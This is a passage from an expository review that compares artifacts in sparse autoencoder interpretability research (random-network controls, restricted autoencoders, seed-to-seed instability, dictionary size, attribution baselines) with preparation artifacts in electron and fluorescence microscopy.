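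In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise, because most latents responded to only one token or a few. For example, the description of one latent at layer 20 of a fully re-randomised Pythia-6.9B refers to individuals or entities with authority over something. Its strongest examples are Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The latent responds to the token "Stark", and the describing model added the idea of authority, as it added the idea of age to "old".

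The noise control had high entropy at every layer, so high entropy alone is not a good sign. One latent in the trained Pythia-6.9B responds to pieces of code and to an unreadable symbol, and its description is a long list of punctuation marks and parts of speech. The trained model stood out because some of its latents responded to many tokens and also had accurate descriptions. In the random versions, descriptions generally got worse as latents responded to more tokens.

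Entropy also misses some of what networks learn. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical writing. These latents would have an entropy close to zero, even though they must use the surrounding text. Researchers could find them by checking how often a latent stays inactive on the token that most often activates it.

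### Where the structure comes from

The overlap in scores has at least three possible explanations. The scores may be too crude to detect what training adds. The latents may describe the text rather than the network. Or a random network may preserve the sparse structure of its input, so that the SAE describes the network correctly. Heap and colleagues seem to have changed their emphasis. An earlier title of their paper, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", sounds like a success for SAEs, while the current title points to a flaw in the metrics.

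They used a toy model to examine the idea that the network preserves structure. Suppose the input is

x = Dz

where z is a long list of feature strengths, of which only a few are large at a time, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. A layer with random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

The same features are active with the same strengths, and only their directions have changed. An SAE trained on the output could find the new directions, which are the columns of WD, and they would correctly describe what is in the activations.

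In a language model, z could record which token is present. A random transformer's skip connections carry the token's embedding up through the layers, so the activations for all occurrences of "Stark" probably stay close together. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the SAEs for the 6.9B model had 262,144 latents, or about five per token. But dictionary size cannot be the whole explanation, because an SAE with only 4,096 latents on Pythia-1B had similar interpretability scores on trained and random models, although its reconstructions were clearly worse. Perhaps 4,096 latents were enough because a few thousand common tokens make up most of any text.

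Real layers do more than multiply by W, so Heap and colleagues also tried small random networks that set negative numbers to zero. One simulation compared inputs that combined 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, to random noise with the same mean and spread. At the same explained variance, an SAE could describe the original structured inputs much more sparsely than the original noise. The difference was small after both had passed through the random network, because the network had made even the noise fairly easy to describe sparsely.

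This complicates the idea that random networks only preserve structure. If they also make noise look sparse, a good sparse description of their activations is weak evidence that the input was sparse. Heap and colleagues similarly found that SAEs could describe GloVe vectors, which are trained word embeddings, more sparsely after a random network had processed them, though the experiment used a single random seed.

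Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserved or added structure matters more in transformers. Their five versions could not settle this because none combines random weights with noise as input. The noise control has trained weights, and its reconstruction errors tended to grow from layer to layer. Heap and colleagues had expected the noise to become easier to reconstruct as it passed through the network.

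For a latent like "Stark", the explanations are mostly compatible. The token has a consistent direction in the random network's activations that the SAE did not create, so the latent isn't an artifact by the working definition. The description's mention of authority is an artifact, because it comes from the labelling. Neither the latent nor a high score for it shows that the network learned anything.

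### One-layer models and chess

Two earlier experiments found clear differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer language model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX text, and the team could not find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

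According to Heap and colleagues, auto-interpretability scores also separated the two one-layer models. They add that their small random models also scored relatively low, so network size may explain part of the disagreement. The two studies largely agree on what the latents respond to, since both found many single-token latents in random networks. Bricken and colleagues treated these latents as a sign of simple structure, but any latent whose activity is easy to predict can get a high fuzzing score.

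Bricken and colleagues had another reason to think that their latents reflected the trained network. An SAE learns only from activations at one point in the network, not from what the network does with them afterwards. If a latent responds to Arabic text and also makes Arabic tokens more likely to come next, the match must come partly from the network. A language model given only a latent's description was right 74 percent of the time about which tokens the latent promotes, compared with 58 percent for single neurons and 50 percent for guessing. In a network with random weights, the later part has not been trained to connect "span" with any particular next word, so this score should fall to around 50 percent. This test would be a useful addition to the comparison between trained and random models.

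The chess evidence comes from *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024). Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers that predict moves in chess and Othello. The moves determine the board position, so they could check the latents against known facts, such as whether there is a knight on f3. Coverage measures how well the best single latent detects each fact. Board reconstruction measures how well latents that were right at least 95 percent of the time on one set of games recover the board in new games. Shi and colleagues summarise the best chess results.

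| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Heap and colleagues reply that chess is very different from language. A word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so the sparse structure of text tends to correspond to concepts. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. An SAE trained on a random network might therefore find meaningful latents in text but not in chess.

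That may be right, but the two studies also measured different things. In the chess study, the researchers chose which properties to look for before examining the latents, and most of those properties could not be read from a single move. For example, whether a knight that moved to f3 is still there ten moves later depends on the moves played since. Auto-interpretability scoring doesn't require properties to be chosen in advance or to depend on earlier context, because the describing model can output a description of any pattern that fits the latent. A closer equivalent in language would be to look for latents that show whether a bracket opened earlier in the text is still open.

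Even the chess measures can overstate what SAEs find. Shi and colleagues note that SAEs at layer 1 reached a board reconstruction of 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares were included, although probes found little information about the board at that layer. Many pieces stay on their starting squares for much of the game, so a latent can often predict them correctly without tracking the position. Excluding these pieces removes that advantage. Shi and colleagues found no equivalent control in the language-model benchmarks they reviewed.

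### Randomising the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues mainly used SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. They trained three restricted versions alongside ordinary SAEs. With a frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays at its random starting value while the encoder learns. With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. With a frozen encoder, what each latent responds to is set at random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

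In the main comparison, the restricted SAEs scored about as well as the fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. In sparse probing, which tests how well a single latent identifies a known property such as the language of a text, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. If these usual scores measured whether an SAE has found the network's features, the restricted versions should have done much worse.

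In the causal editing test, researchers try to change one fact without changing others. For example, they replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language spoken there.

No single restricted version achieved all of these scores. The results below are for one common SAE design, with about 160 latents active per token.

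| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for sparse probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. Neither decoder matched full training on both tests.

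The causal editing score is also easy to misread. It averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 (0 on the first measure and about 1 on the second). Fully trained SAEs scored 0.22 above that level, and SAEs with a frozen decoder scored only 0.05 above it. At layer 19 of the same model, even fully trained SAEs scored just 0.51, so the near-identical scores of the restricted versions there provide very little information.

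The sparse probing result is more of a problem for SAEs. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the frozen decoder kept most of the gain from full training. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a given property by chance. The gap was wider at layer 19. For a second SAE design, JumpReLU, full training scored 0.81 and the best restricted version scored 0.74.

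Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with restricted ones on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, making 30 statistical comparisons for each measure with three runs per SAE. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. With only three runs, it is easy to miss a real difference, so the other comparisons don't show that the restricted SAEs were equally good.

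### How random a frozen autoencoder is

The restricted SAEs were only partly random. An interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and both versions with a restricted decoder had an encoder that was free to learn. The soft-frozen SAE's score of 0.88, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE of the same design, therefore doesn't show that random patterns of activity are easy to interpret. The SAE with a frozen encoder is a more direct test, and only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7. That is still surprisingly many, but these latents responded to random directions in a trained network, and those directions may reflect things the network had learned.

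The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than Korznikov and colleagues suggest. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and u the direction of a feature perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The latent can then move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

Its cosine similarity with the starting point is exactly 0.8, so the move is allowed, and its similarity with the feature is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with a given feature. The best of 73,728 random directions would usually reach only about 0.09.

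Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any latent can line up with an arbitrary feature. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must do well by combining nearly fixed random directions. The calculation rules out a perfect match but not a similarity of 0.6, which may be enough for a latent to be useful.

Their own tests with stricter limits fit this reading. When the directors had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 with their starting points, the SAE explained 69 percent of the variance and scored 0.681 for causal editing. With directions fixed at the same kind of random start, the figures were 43 percent and 0.562. The directions' small movements must have accounted for much of the performance. Sparse probing didn't improve similarly, which makes it harder to attribute the probing score to learned directions.

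Ordinary SAEs may also stay fairly close to their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues found that a tenth of the way through training, many directions in an unrestricted SAE still had a similarity of around 0.8 with their initial values. By then, the SAE already explained 82 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end. They suggest that SAEs may improve mostly through small adjustments, called lazy training, but they do not claim to have confirmed this. If they are right, an ordinary latent could be a mixture of a feature and randomness left over from initialization.

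They also compared trained SAEs with completely untrained ones on CLIP, a network that links images and text. At layers 3 and 9, some latents from the trained SAEs responded to clearer visual concepts, but at layers 5 and 7 many were as ambiguous as those from the untrained SAEs. This comparison relied on looking at example images, so it is less systematic than the language-model results.

### Weak scores and better tests

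A later paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), supports the view that the scores are part of the problem. It examined SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. Two of the tests remove selected latents and measure the effect on probes. When they removed 500 latents at a time, the scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. Chanin recommends against using either test.

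The tests in Korznikov and colleagues' headline comparison did better, but small differences in them can still be noise. Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Two single scores had to differ by at least 0.035 in sparse probing and 0.016 in interpretability for the difference to be reliable. By this standard, the 0.03 gap in sparse probing is too small to trust from single runs. The 0.03 gap in interpretability is large enough, although the two studies scored interpretability slightly differently.

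Reconstruction error separated different SAEs more clearly than any of the scores in Chanin's audit did. It was also the measure on which fully trained SAEs most consistently beat the restricted ones. But good reconstruction is not enough to identify features, because SAEs can reconstruct artificial data well while missing most of the features researchers put into it.

Korznikov and colleagues criticize how SAEs are currently evaluated, but they don't conclude that SAEs have failed. They recommend training all three restricted versions alongside every new SAE design, with the same data and settings, and examining the gap between the full and restricted versions separately for each score. Heap and colleagues also recommend routine comparisons with random networks, and say that SAEs may well capture things in trained networks that random ones lack.

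*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that random networks and random SAE parts test for different sources of apparent interpretability. Comparison with a random network shows whether a score depends on what the network learned in training, and comparison with a random decoder shows whether it depends on the SAE finding the right directions.

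A harder test of the descriptions could help with both problems. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a description as weakly supported if the only evidence for it is selected passages where the latent is active. It has moderate support if it predicts the latent's activity on new passages. Stronger support requires testing it on difficult counterexamples, which are passages that fit the description but may not activate the latent. For the latent described in terms of authority, a good counterexample would be a passage about an owner or ruler who isn't called Stark. The description predicts that the latent will be active there, but it probably won't be.

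## Changing the preparation and seeing what changes

A microscopist who has no blank can prepare the same specimen twice, changing one setting, and compare the images. Microscopists tested mesosomes this way by leaving out the fixative. The method also helps with unavoidable damage, if the damage changes with the setting in a recognisable way.

### Following the knife

Cutting frozen cells damages them badly. *Cutting artefacts and cutting process in vitreous sections for cryo-electron microscopy* (Al-Amoudi, Studer and Dubochet, 2005) lists knife marks, compression, crevasses (cracks in the section) and chatter (regular ripples in its thickness). *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* points out that microscopists can account for this damage because it always follows the direction of the cut.

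Compression is the clearest case. *An oscillating cryo-knife reduces cutting-induced deformation of vitreous ultrathin sections* (2003) reports that a knife compressed sections by 40 to 45 percent without vibration, but by only 15 to 25 percent when it vibrated 20,000 to 25,000 times a second. In *Compression and crevasses in vitreous sections under different cutting conditions*, Han, Zuber and Dubochet (2008) varied the cutting speed and knife angle, and report that good conditions can reduce or even prevent both compression and crevasses.

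At 40 percent compression, a round vesicle 100 nanometres across measures 60 nanometres along the cut and still about 100 across it. A biologist cannot tell from one picture whether the vesicle was already oval in the cell. To find out, the biologist can turn the frozen block by 90 degrees before cutting the next section. If cutting caused the oval shape, the short side will turn relative to the rest of the cell. A second check is to use the vibrating knife, which would leave the same vesicle measuring 75 to 85 nanometres along the cut. Stretching the picture back by a single factor would not correct the distortion. *High-resolution cryo-electron microscopy on macromolecular complexes and cell organelles* notes that compression affects different structures in one section to very different degrees.

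Comparing an image with the direction of the cut can also reveal damage that is hard to see. *In situ high-resolution cryo-EM reconstructions from CEMOVIS* (2025) describes a computer search of 933 images of frozen yeast sections for the larger of the ribosome's two parts. The search found about 28,000, which tended to lie in long patches. In more than 80 of the 100 images with the most detections, the patches ran within 20 degrees of the crevasses, which lie parallel to the knife's edge. The patches could not be located from the brightness of the image. A biologist who did not know how the knife had moved might have concluded that yeast arranges its ribosomes in bands. The researchers think that cutting damaged the ribosomes between the patches or pushed them aside. The ribosomes they did find were intact enough to give a structure at close to atomic resolution, so only their arrangement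 is a suspected artifact.

In general, a structure is suspect if it changes with a processing setting while the specimen stays the same. It may still be real, because a setting can also reveal a real structure, as fixing and staining do for the region that holds a bacterium's DNA.

### Changing only the seed

The purest test of this kind for an SAE is to change the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting values and is unrelated to the network under study. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same network with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed.

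Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 3,000 in another, or to none. To match them, Paulo and Belrose measured the cosine similarity between the latents' directions and used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Repeatedly taking the most similar remaining pair can miss that pairing. Suppose latent 1 in one SAE has a similarity of 0.9 with latent X in the other and 0.85 with latent Y, while latent 2 has 0.8 with X and 0.1 with Y. Pairing 1 with X first leaves 2 with Y, for a total similarity of 1.0, whereas pairing 1 with Y and 2 with X gives 1.65.

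They ran the algorithm once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's. Two latents counted as a match only if both runs paired them and both similarities were at least 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is far closer than chance would produce, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour instead made little difference to the results.

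By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many seeds were added.

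Many of the unmatched latents look sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The algorithm paired it with a latent in the other SAE that had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second SAE might never have learned that the first pattern existed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break up activations, but not a complete list of the features a network uses.

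Other settings changed the overlap too. It fell when the SAEs had more latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with a penalty on total activation strength than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents. Earlier studies had found over 90 percent agreement between seeds on GPT-2, but their SAEs had fewer latents and used the penalty.

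Training time is easy to get wrong because reconstruction can level off while the latents are still changing. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when two SAEs agreed no better than random dictionaries would. Their agreement kept rising for more than a thousand epochs and ended at 0.73, 2.44 times the random level. That random level, about 0.3, was much higher than in a large model because this network's activations had only 128 dimensions.

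A shared seed can also create agreement between SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Another group had used this collection to match latents between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the success of that matching probably depended on the shared seed. This is plausible because Korznikov and colleagues observed that latents can stay close to their random starting directions during training.

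### Making the result repeatable

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs give nearly the same dictionary and also make nearly the same latents active on each input. The first requirement can be met without the second. For example, two SAEs could share a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). One could reconstruct the activation (1.4, 1.4) as 1.4 times the sum of the first two directions, and the other could reconstruct it as the sum of the last two.

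They changed the TopK design in three steps. First, they let latents have negative strengths, so that one latent can cover two opposite directions. Next, they added a penalty that pushes latents likely to be active together towards being perpendicular. Finally, they gave the encoder five rounds of calculation instead of one. The table shows how closely pairs of SAEs agreed on artificial data, made by adding up known random directions, and on activations from Pythia-160M. Overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

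| SAE | Artificial data: similarity of directions | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia: similarity of directions | Pythia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative strengths | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the penalty added | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the five-round encoder added | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The full design is almost perfectly repeatable on artificial data, but on Pythia it is slightly less repeatable than the ordinary design. With 40 latents active per token, an overlap of 0.375 means two runs typically agree on about 22 of them. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the more complex encoder. Another possibility is that real activations are not sums of a few directions. Their proof guarantees agreement only as the reconstruction error approaches zero, and the error was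 0.148 on Pythia, compared with 0.001 on the artificial data.

Differences between seeds matter when researchers put the latents to use. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied AION-1, a network that can estimate a galaxy's brightness from an image and a map of where a survey detected objects. Moving the galaxy's mark on the map away from its true position made the estimate collapse, even though the image stayed the same. Kendiukhov built a correction from SAE latents, added it to the network's activations and measured how much of the drop in estimated brightness this reversed.

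Across 15 SAEs, the correction restored between 26.0 and 74.7 percent. Three SAEs that differed only in their seed restored 62.8, 63.9 and 45.5 percent. A much simpler correction, the difference between the average activations with a correct map and with a displaced one, restored 64.3 percent and beat 13 of the 15 SAEs. Reconstruction quality did not predict which SAE would work, and Kendiukhov concludes that only averaging over seeds reduces this variance.

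A precise average requires many training runs. The three results above have a mean of 57.4 and a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the mean is uncertain by about 6 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take around 27 seeds. Even then, the average would only show how well this kind of SAE tends to work, not which of the 27 dictionaries describes the network.

### What each type of autoencoder can find

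Changing the seed does not change the SAE's design. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues argue in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that each design can isolate only concepts arranged the way its encoder assumes.

An example with three concepts on one line shows why. Suppose their activations form tight clusters at −2, 1 and 3. In a standard SAE, a latent has the strength max(0, ex + c), so it is active only on one side of a threshold. The latent max(0, x − 2) responds only to the cluster at 3, and max(0, −x − 1) only to the one at −2. No latent of this form can respond only to the cluster at 1, because any latent active there is also active at −2 or 3.

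A TopK SAE that keeps one latent has a different limitation. Without offsets, it keeps the same latent for the clusters at 1 and 3. Each latent's score is its encoder weight times x, and the SAE keeps the latent with the highest score. Every score is three times as large at 3 as at 1, so the ranking doesn't change. The SAE can separate these two clusters only from the one at −2, which lies in the opposite direction. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE whose latents respond to distance from a reference point. With reference points at −2, 1 and 3, it can isolate all three clusters.

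They found much the same with clusters in two dimensions. Standard latents isolated an outlying concept perfectly, with an F1 score of 1 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms). For a concept closer to the centre, their F1 never exceeded 0.5, the score of a latent that responds to that concept and two others of equal size. SpaDE scored 1 on both.

TopK is also limited by using the same number of latents for every input. Hindupur and colleagues made five concepts with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80 percent of a concept's variation only when it could use more latents than the concept had dimensions. A number of latents that suits a low-dimensional concept will therefore be too small to describe a high-dimensional one well.

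A selective stain is a fair comparison, though Hindupur and colleagues do not make it. A dye that binds to fat shows where the fat is, and nobody concludes from the pale areas that the tissue has no muscle. An SAE is more misleading because the concept it misses still activates a latent. In the example on the line, the cluster at 1 activates the same latent as one of its neighbours, so it looks like part of a broader concept.

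The concept may still be recoverable from several latents together. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out when one standard latent can isolate a concept and when a group can. On the line, the cluster at 1 is the only one for which max(0, x) and max(0, 2 − x) are both active. A researcher would miss this concept by describing latents one at a time but could find it by looking at combinations.

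SpaDE also relies on assumptions, including that concepts are separated from one another. In the two-dimensional test, it split one concept into two. Hindupur and colleagues tested it mostly on concepts that exclude each other, such as types of object in a photograph, and do not recommend it for every purpose.

### Larger dictionaries

Dictionary size also changes the latents. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* distinguishes two kinds of latents that a larger SAE can add. Some capture patterns that the smaller SAE missed, and these mainly improve reconstruction. Others are narrower versions of latents the smaller SAE already had, and these mainly reduce the sparsity penalty.

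The narrower versions come from feature splitting. One SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Larger SAEs had separate latents for the digits, the letters and the base64 that encodes ordinary characters. In a related effect called absorption, the general latent remains but doesn't activate when a more specific one activates instead. A latent for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because another latent activates on that word.

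The sparsity penalty alone can produce this, for the same reason that it favours combined latents. When the input is "lion", activating one latent that covers both the word and its first letter incurs a smaller penalty than activating two separate ones, so the L latent doesn't activate.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves more generally that, under this kind of penalty, no latent in an optimal dictionary is active only when another one is. A specific concept occurs only where its general concept does, so an SAE has to break up any such pair. Splitting is therefore not evidence that the network lacks the general concept. Dorrell also shows that a wide enough dictionary would keep dividing until every direction in the data had its own latent.

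Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026) reached a more hopeful result. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70 percent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Some general latents also disappeared and came back. For texts with various openings, the table shows the share that activated the "starts with a" latent in one of the models.

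| Number of latents in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |

In the larger SAE, separate latents had taken over most of the texts beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". In much larger SAEs, a latent for the general prefix worked well again. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many latents per text as the largest ones, so they suspect that too strict a limit on active latents caused the dip.

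Differences in method and scope help reconcile the two accounts. Dorrell analysed a penalty on total strength, while Peng and colleagues fixed the number of active latents and raised it for larger dictionaries. Their result also concerns the most common patterns. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 directions, or roughly 2 percent of the largest dictionary. Common latents can be stable while most of the rare ones change from run to run, as Paulo and Belrose found in a different kind of model.

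Splitting also complicates the comparison between seeds, because one-to-one matching counts a latent as missing when the other SAE has divided it into several. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) recommends comparing groups of latents and whole dictionaries as well.

### Changing the baseline of an attribution map

Attribution maps have settings that researchers can vary in the same way. Integrated gradients, for example, compares the photograph with a baseline, usually a black image. It averages each pixel's slopes between the two images and multiplies that average by the pixel's difference from the baseline.

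A simple penguin detector might look at two pixels, a white one on the belly (x₁ = 1) and a black one on the back (x₂ = 0), and compute S = x₁ − x₂. The slope is always 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so the scores are easy to calculate.

| Baseline | Score for the belly | Score for the back |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The network uses the pixel on the penguin's back and the one on its belly equally, but the map made with a black baseline leaves out the back, and the map made with a white baseline leaves out the belly. Each map is correct for the comparison with its own baseline. The artifact arises when someone concludes from the black-baseline map that the network ignores the back. Changing the baseline to white exposes the mistake because the dark area of the map moves from the back to the belly.

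Comparing methods can also be informative if we don't expect them to agree. For example, suppose two networks each take the same two pixels as input, and both pixels have the value 1. The "either" network computes min(1, x₁ + x₂), so one bright pixel is enough to produce an output of 1. The "both" network computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), so both pixels must be bright. Occlusion, another common method, sets one pixel to zero and records how far the output falls.

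| Method | Score per pixel, "either" network | Score per pixel, "both" network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients gives the same scores for the two networks. The gradient and occlusion give different scores, but for the "either" network they score both pixels the same as a pixel the network doesn't use. None of the methods has malfunctioned. Going with the majority would mean concluding that the two pixels are irrelevant to the "either" network, even though removing both would reduce its output to zero.

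### What recurrence is worth

SAEs can differ in the same harmless way. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as a circle in a plane, with activations spread evenly around it. One SAE covers the plane with three latents 120 degrees apart, and another does the same with its latents turned by 60 degrees. By symmetry, they reconstruct the activations equally well. The highest similarity between latents from different SAEs is cos 60° = 0.5, so under the usual threshold none of them match, although both sets span the same plane. The two SAEs are a little like two stains that bring out different parts of one tissue.

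Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens in practice. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent in one of them reappeared in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the others, but most reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Together, the unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. These dimensions were much the same from seed to seed, but each SAE divided them up differently.

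They also tested whether stable latents are better by other measures. Removing stable latents from the reconstruction damaged it, and GPT-2's next-token prediction, far more than removing unstable ones. This held even when they removed four times as many unstable latents, because these are active less often. Language-model descriptions were also more accurate for stable latents, and less often about fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose likewise found higher average description scores for latents that recurred across more seeds. The prediction result is stronger evidence than the descriptions, since latents from untrained networks can also have good descriptions.

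It is less clear that a more stable dictionary is more useful as a whole. Gerasimov and colleagues built one from latents that recurred across runs, and it did about as well as an ordinary SAE on standard benchmarks. The versions Nelson and colleagues compared differed by at most 0.003 on sparse probing, well within the noise Chanin measured for that test.

Recurrence can also come from a bias that all the runs share, such as training text in which two features almost always occur together. Researchers can test for this by changing the text. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text and found that 26 to 59 percent of the directions matched, compared with at most 15 percent for principal component analysis. Even a latent that recurs when the text changes may not reflect anything the network learned, since the latent for "Stark" would probably recur across seeds in an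 untrained network too.

Latents with similar directions may not have similar effects either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes removing each latent of a matched pair in turn and checking whether the network's output changes the same way. In DINOv2, an image network, a larger share of pairs passed at layer 11 than at layer 6.

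## Testing a structure by intervening on the network

Microscopists can find out what a fixative does by looking at the same cell before and after adding it. They could not do this with mesosomes, because a bacterium does not survive the vacuum of an electron microscope, but they can with fluorescent proteins, which glow in living cells under a light microscope. In *Fixation can change the appearance of phase separation in living cells*, Irgen-Gioro, Yoshida and colleagues (2022) imaged live human cells, added the fixative paraformaldehyde, waited ten minutes and imaged the same cells again.

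According to *When fixation creates fiction* (Miné-Hattab, 2023), about 30 percent of the proteins in the cell nucleus gather in condensates, which are compartments without a membrane. Some condensates may form the way oil separates from water. Many studies have treated bright dots in fixed cells as evidence of such separation.

| Protein | Change after fixing |
|---|---|
| Fragments of EWS, FUS and TAF15 with a green fluorescent tag | More droplets, larger and with more contrast |
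| The TAF15 fragment with a red tag, DsRed2 | Large droplets stay the same, thousands of small ones appear |
| The TAF15 fragment with another tag, HaloTag | Droplets shrink, fade or vanish |
| Whole FUS, TAF15 joined to a protein called FTH1, and EWS::FLI1 | No significant change |

In one cell, the EWS fragment was spread evenly through the nucleus until fixing produced many droplets. With the TAF15 fragment, fixing added droplets when the protein carried either of two tags but removed them when it carried a third, so the effect also depends on the tag. Most of these cells were also producing far more of the protein than usual. Comparing live and fixed images isolates the effect of the fixative, but the live cells had also been prepared for imaging.

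### Why fixing moves the protein

Irgen-Gioro and colleagues explain the changes with a simple model. Molecules enter droplets at a rate k₁ and leave at a rate k₂. The fixative locks them in place at a rate k₃ inside a droplet and k₄ outside. If a share p of the protein is in droplets at the start, the share after fixing is

k₃(k₁ + p·k₄) / (k₁k₃ + k₂k₄ + k₃k₄)

Suppose 20 percent of the molecules start in droplets, with k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.8 per second. If the fixative works three times as fast inside droplets as outside (k₃ = 0.15, k₄ = 0.05), the fixed cell has 41 percent in droplets. If it works three times as fast outside, the fixed cell has 8 percent. A molecule moves in and out several times before it is fixed, so faster fixing on one side raises the share fixed there. If both fixing rates are equal, the share in droplets stays at 20 percent. It also stays close to 20 percent if molecules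 are fixed before they have time to move. Multiplying k₃ and k₄ in the first example by 100 gives 22 percent.

In an older model, the fixative spreads inwards and catches free molecules near the edge of the cell first. *Visualizing Protein Localizations in Fixed Cells* points out that this would always draw molecules out of the droplets, so the model cannot explain why some droplets grow.

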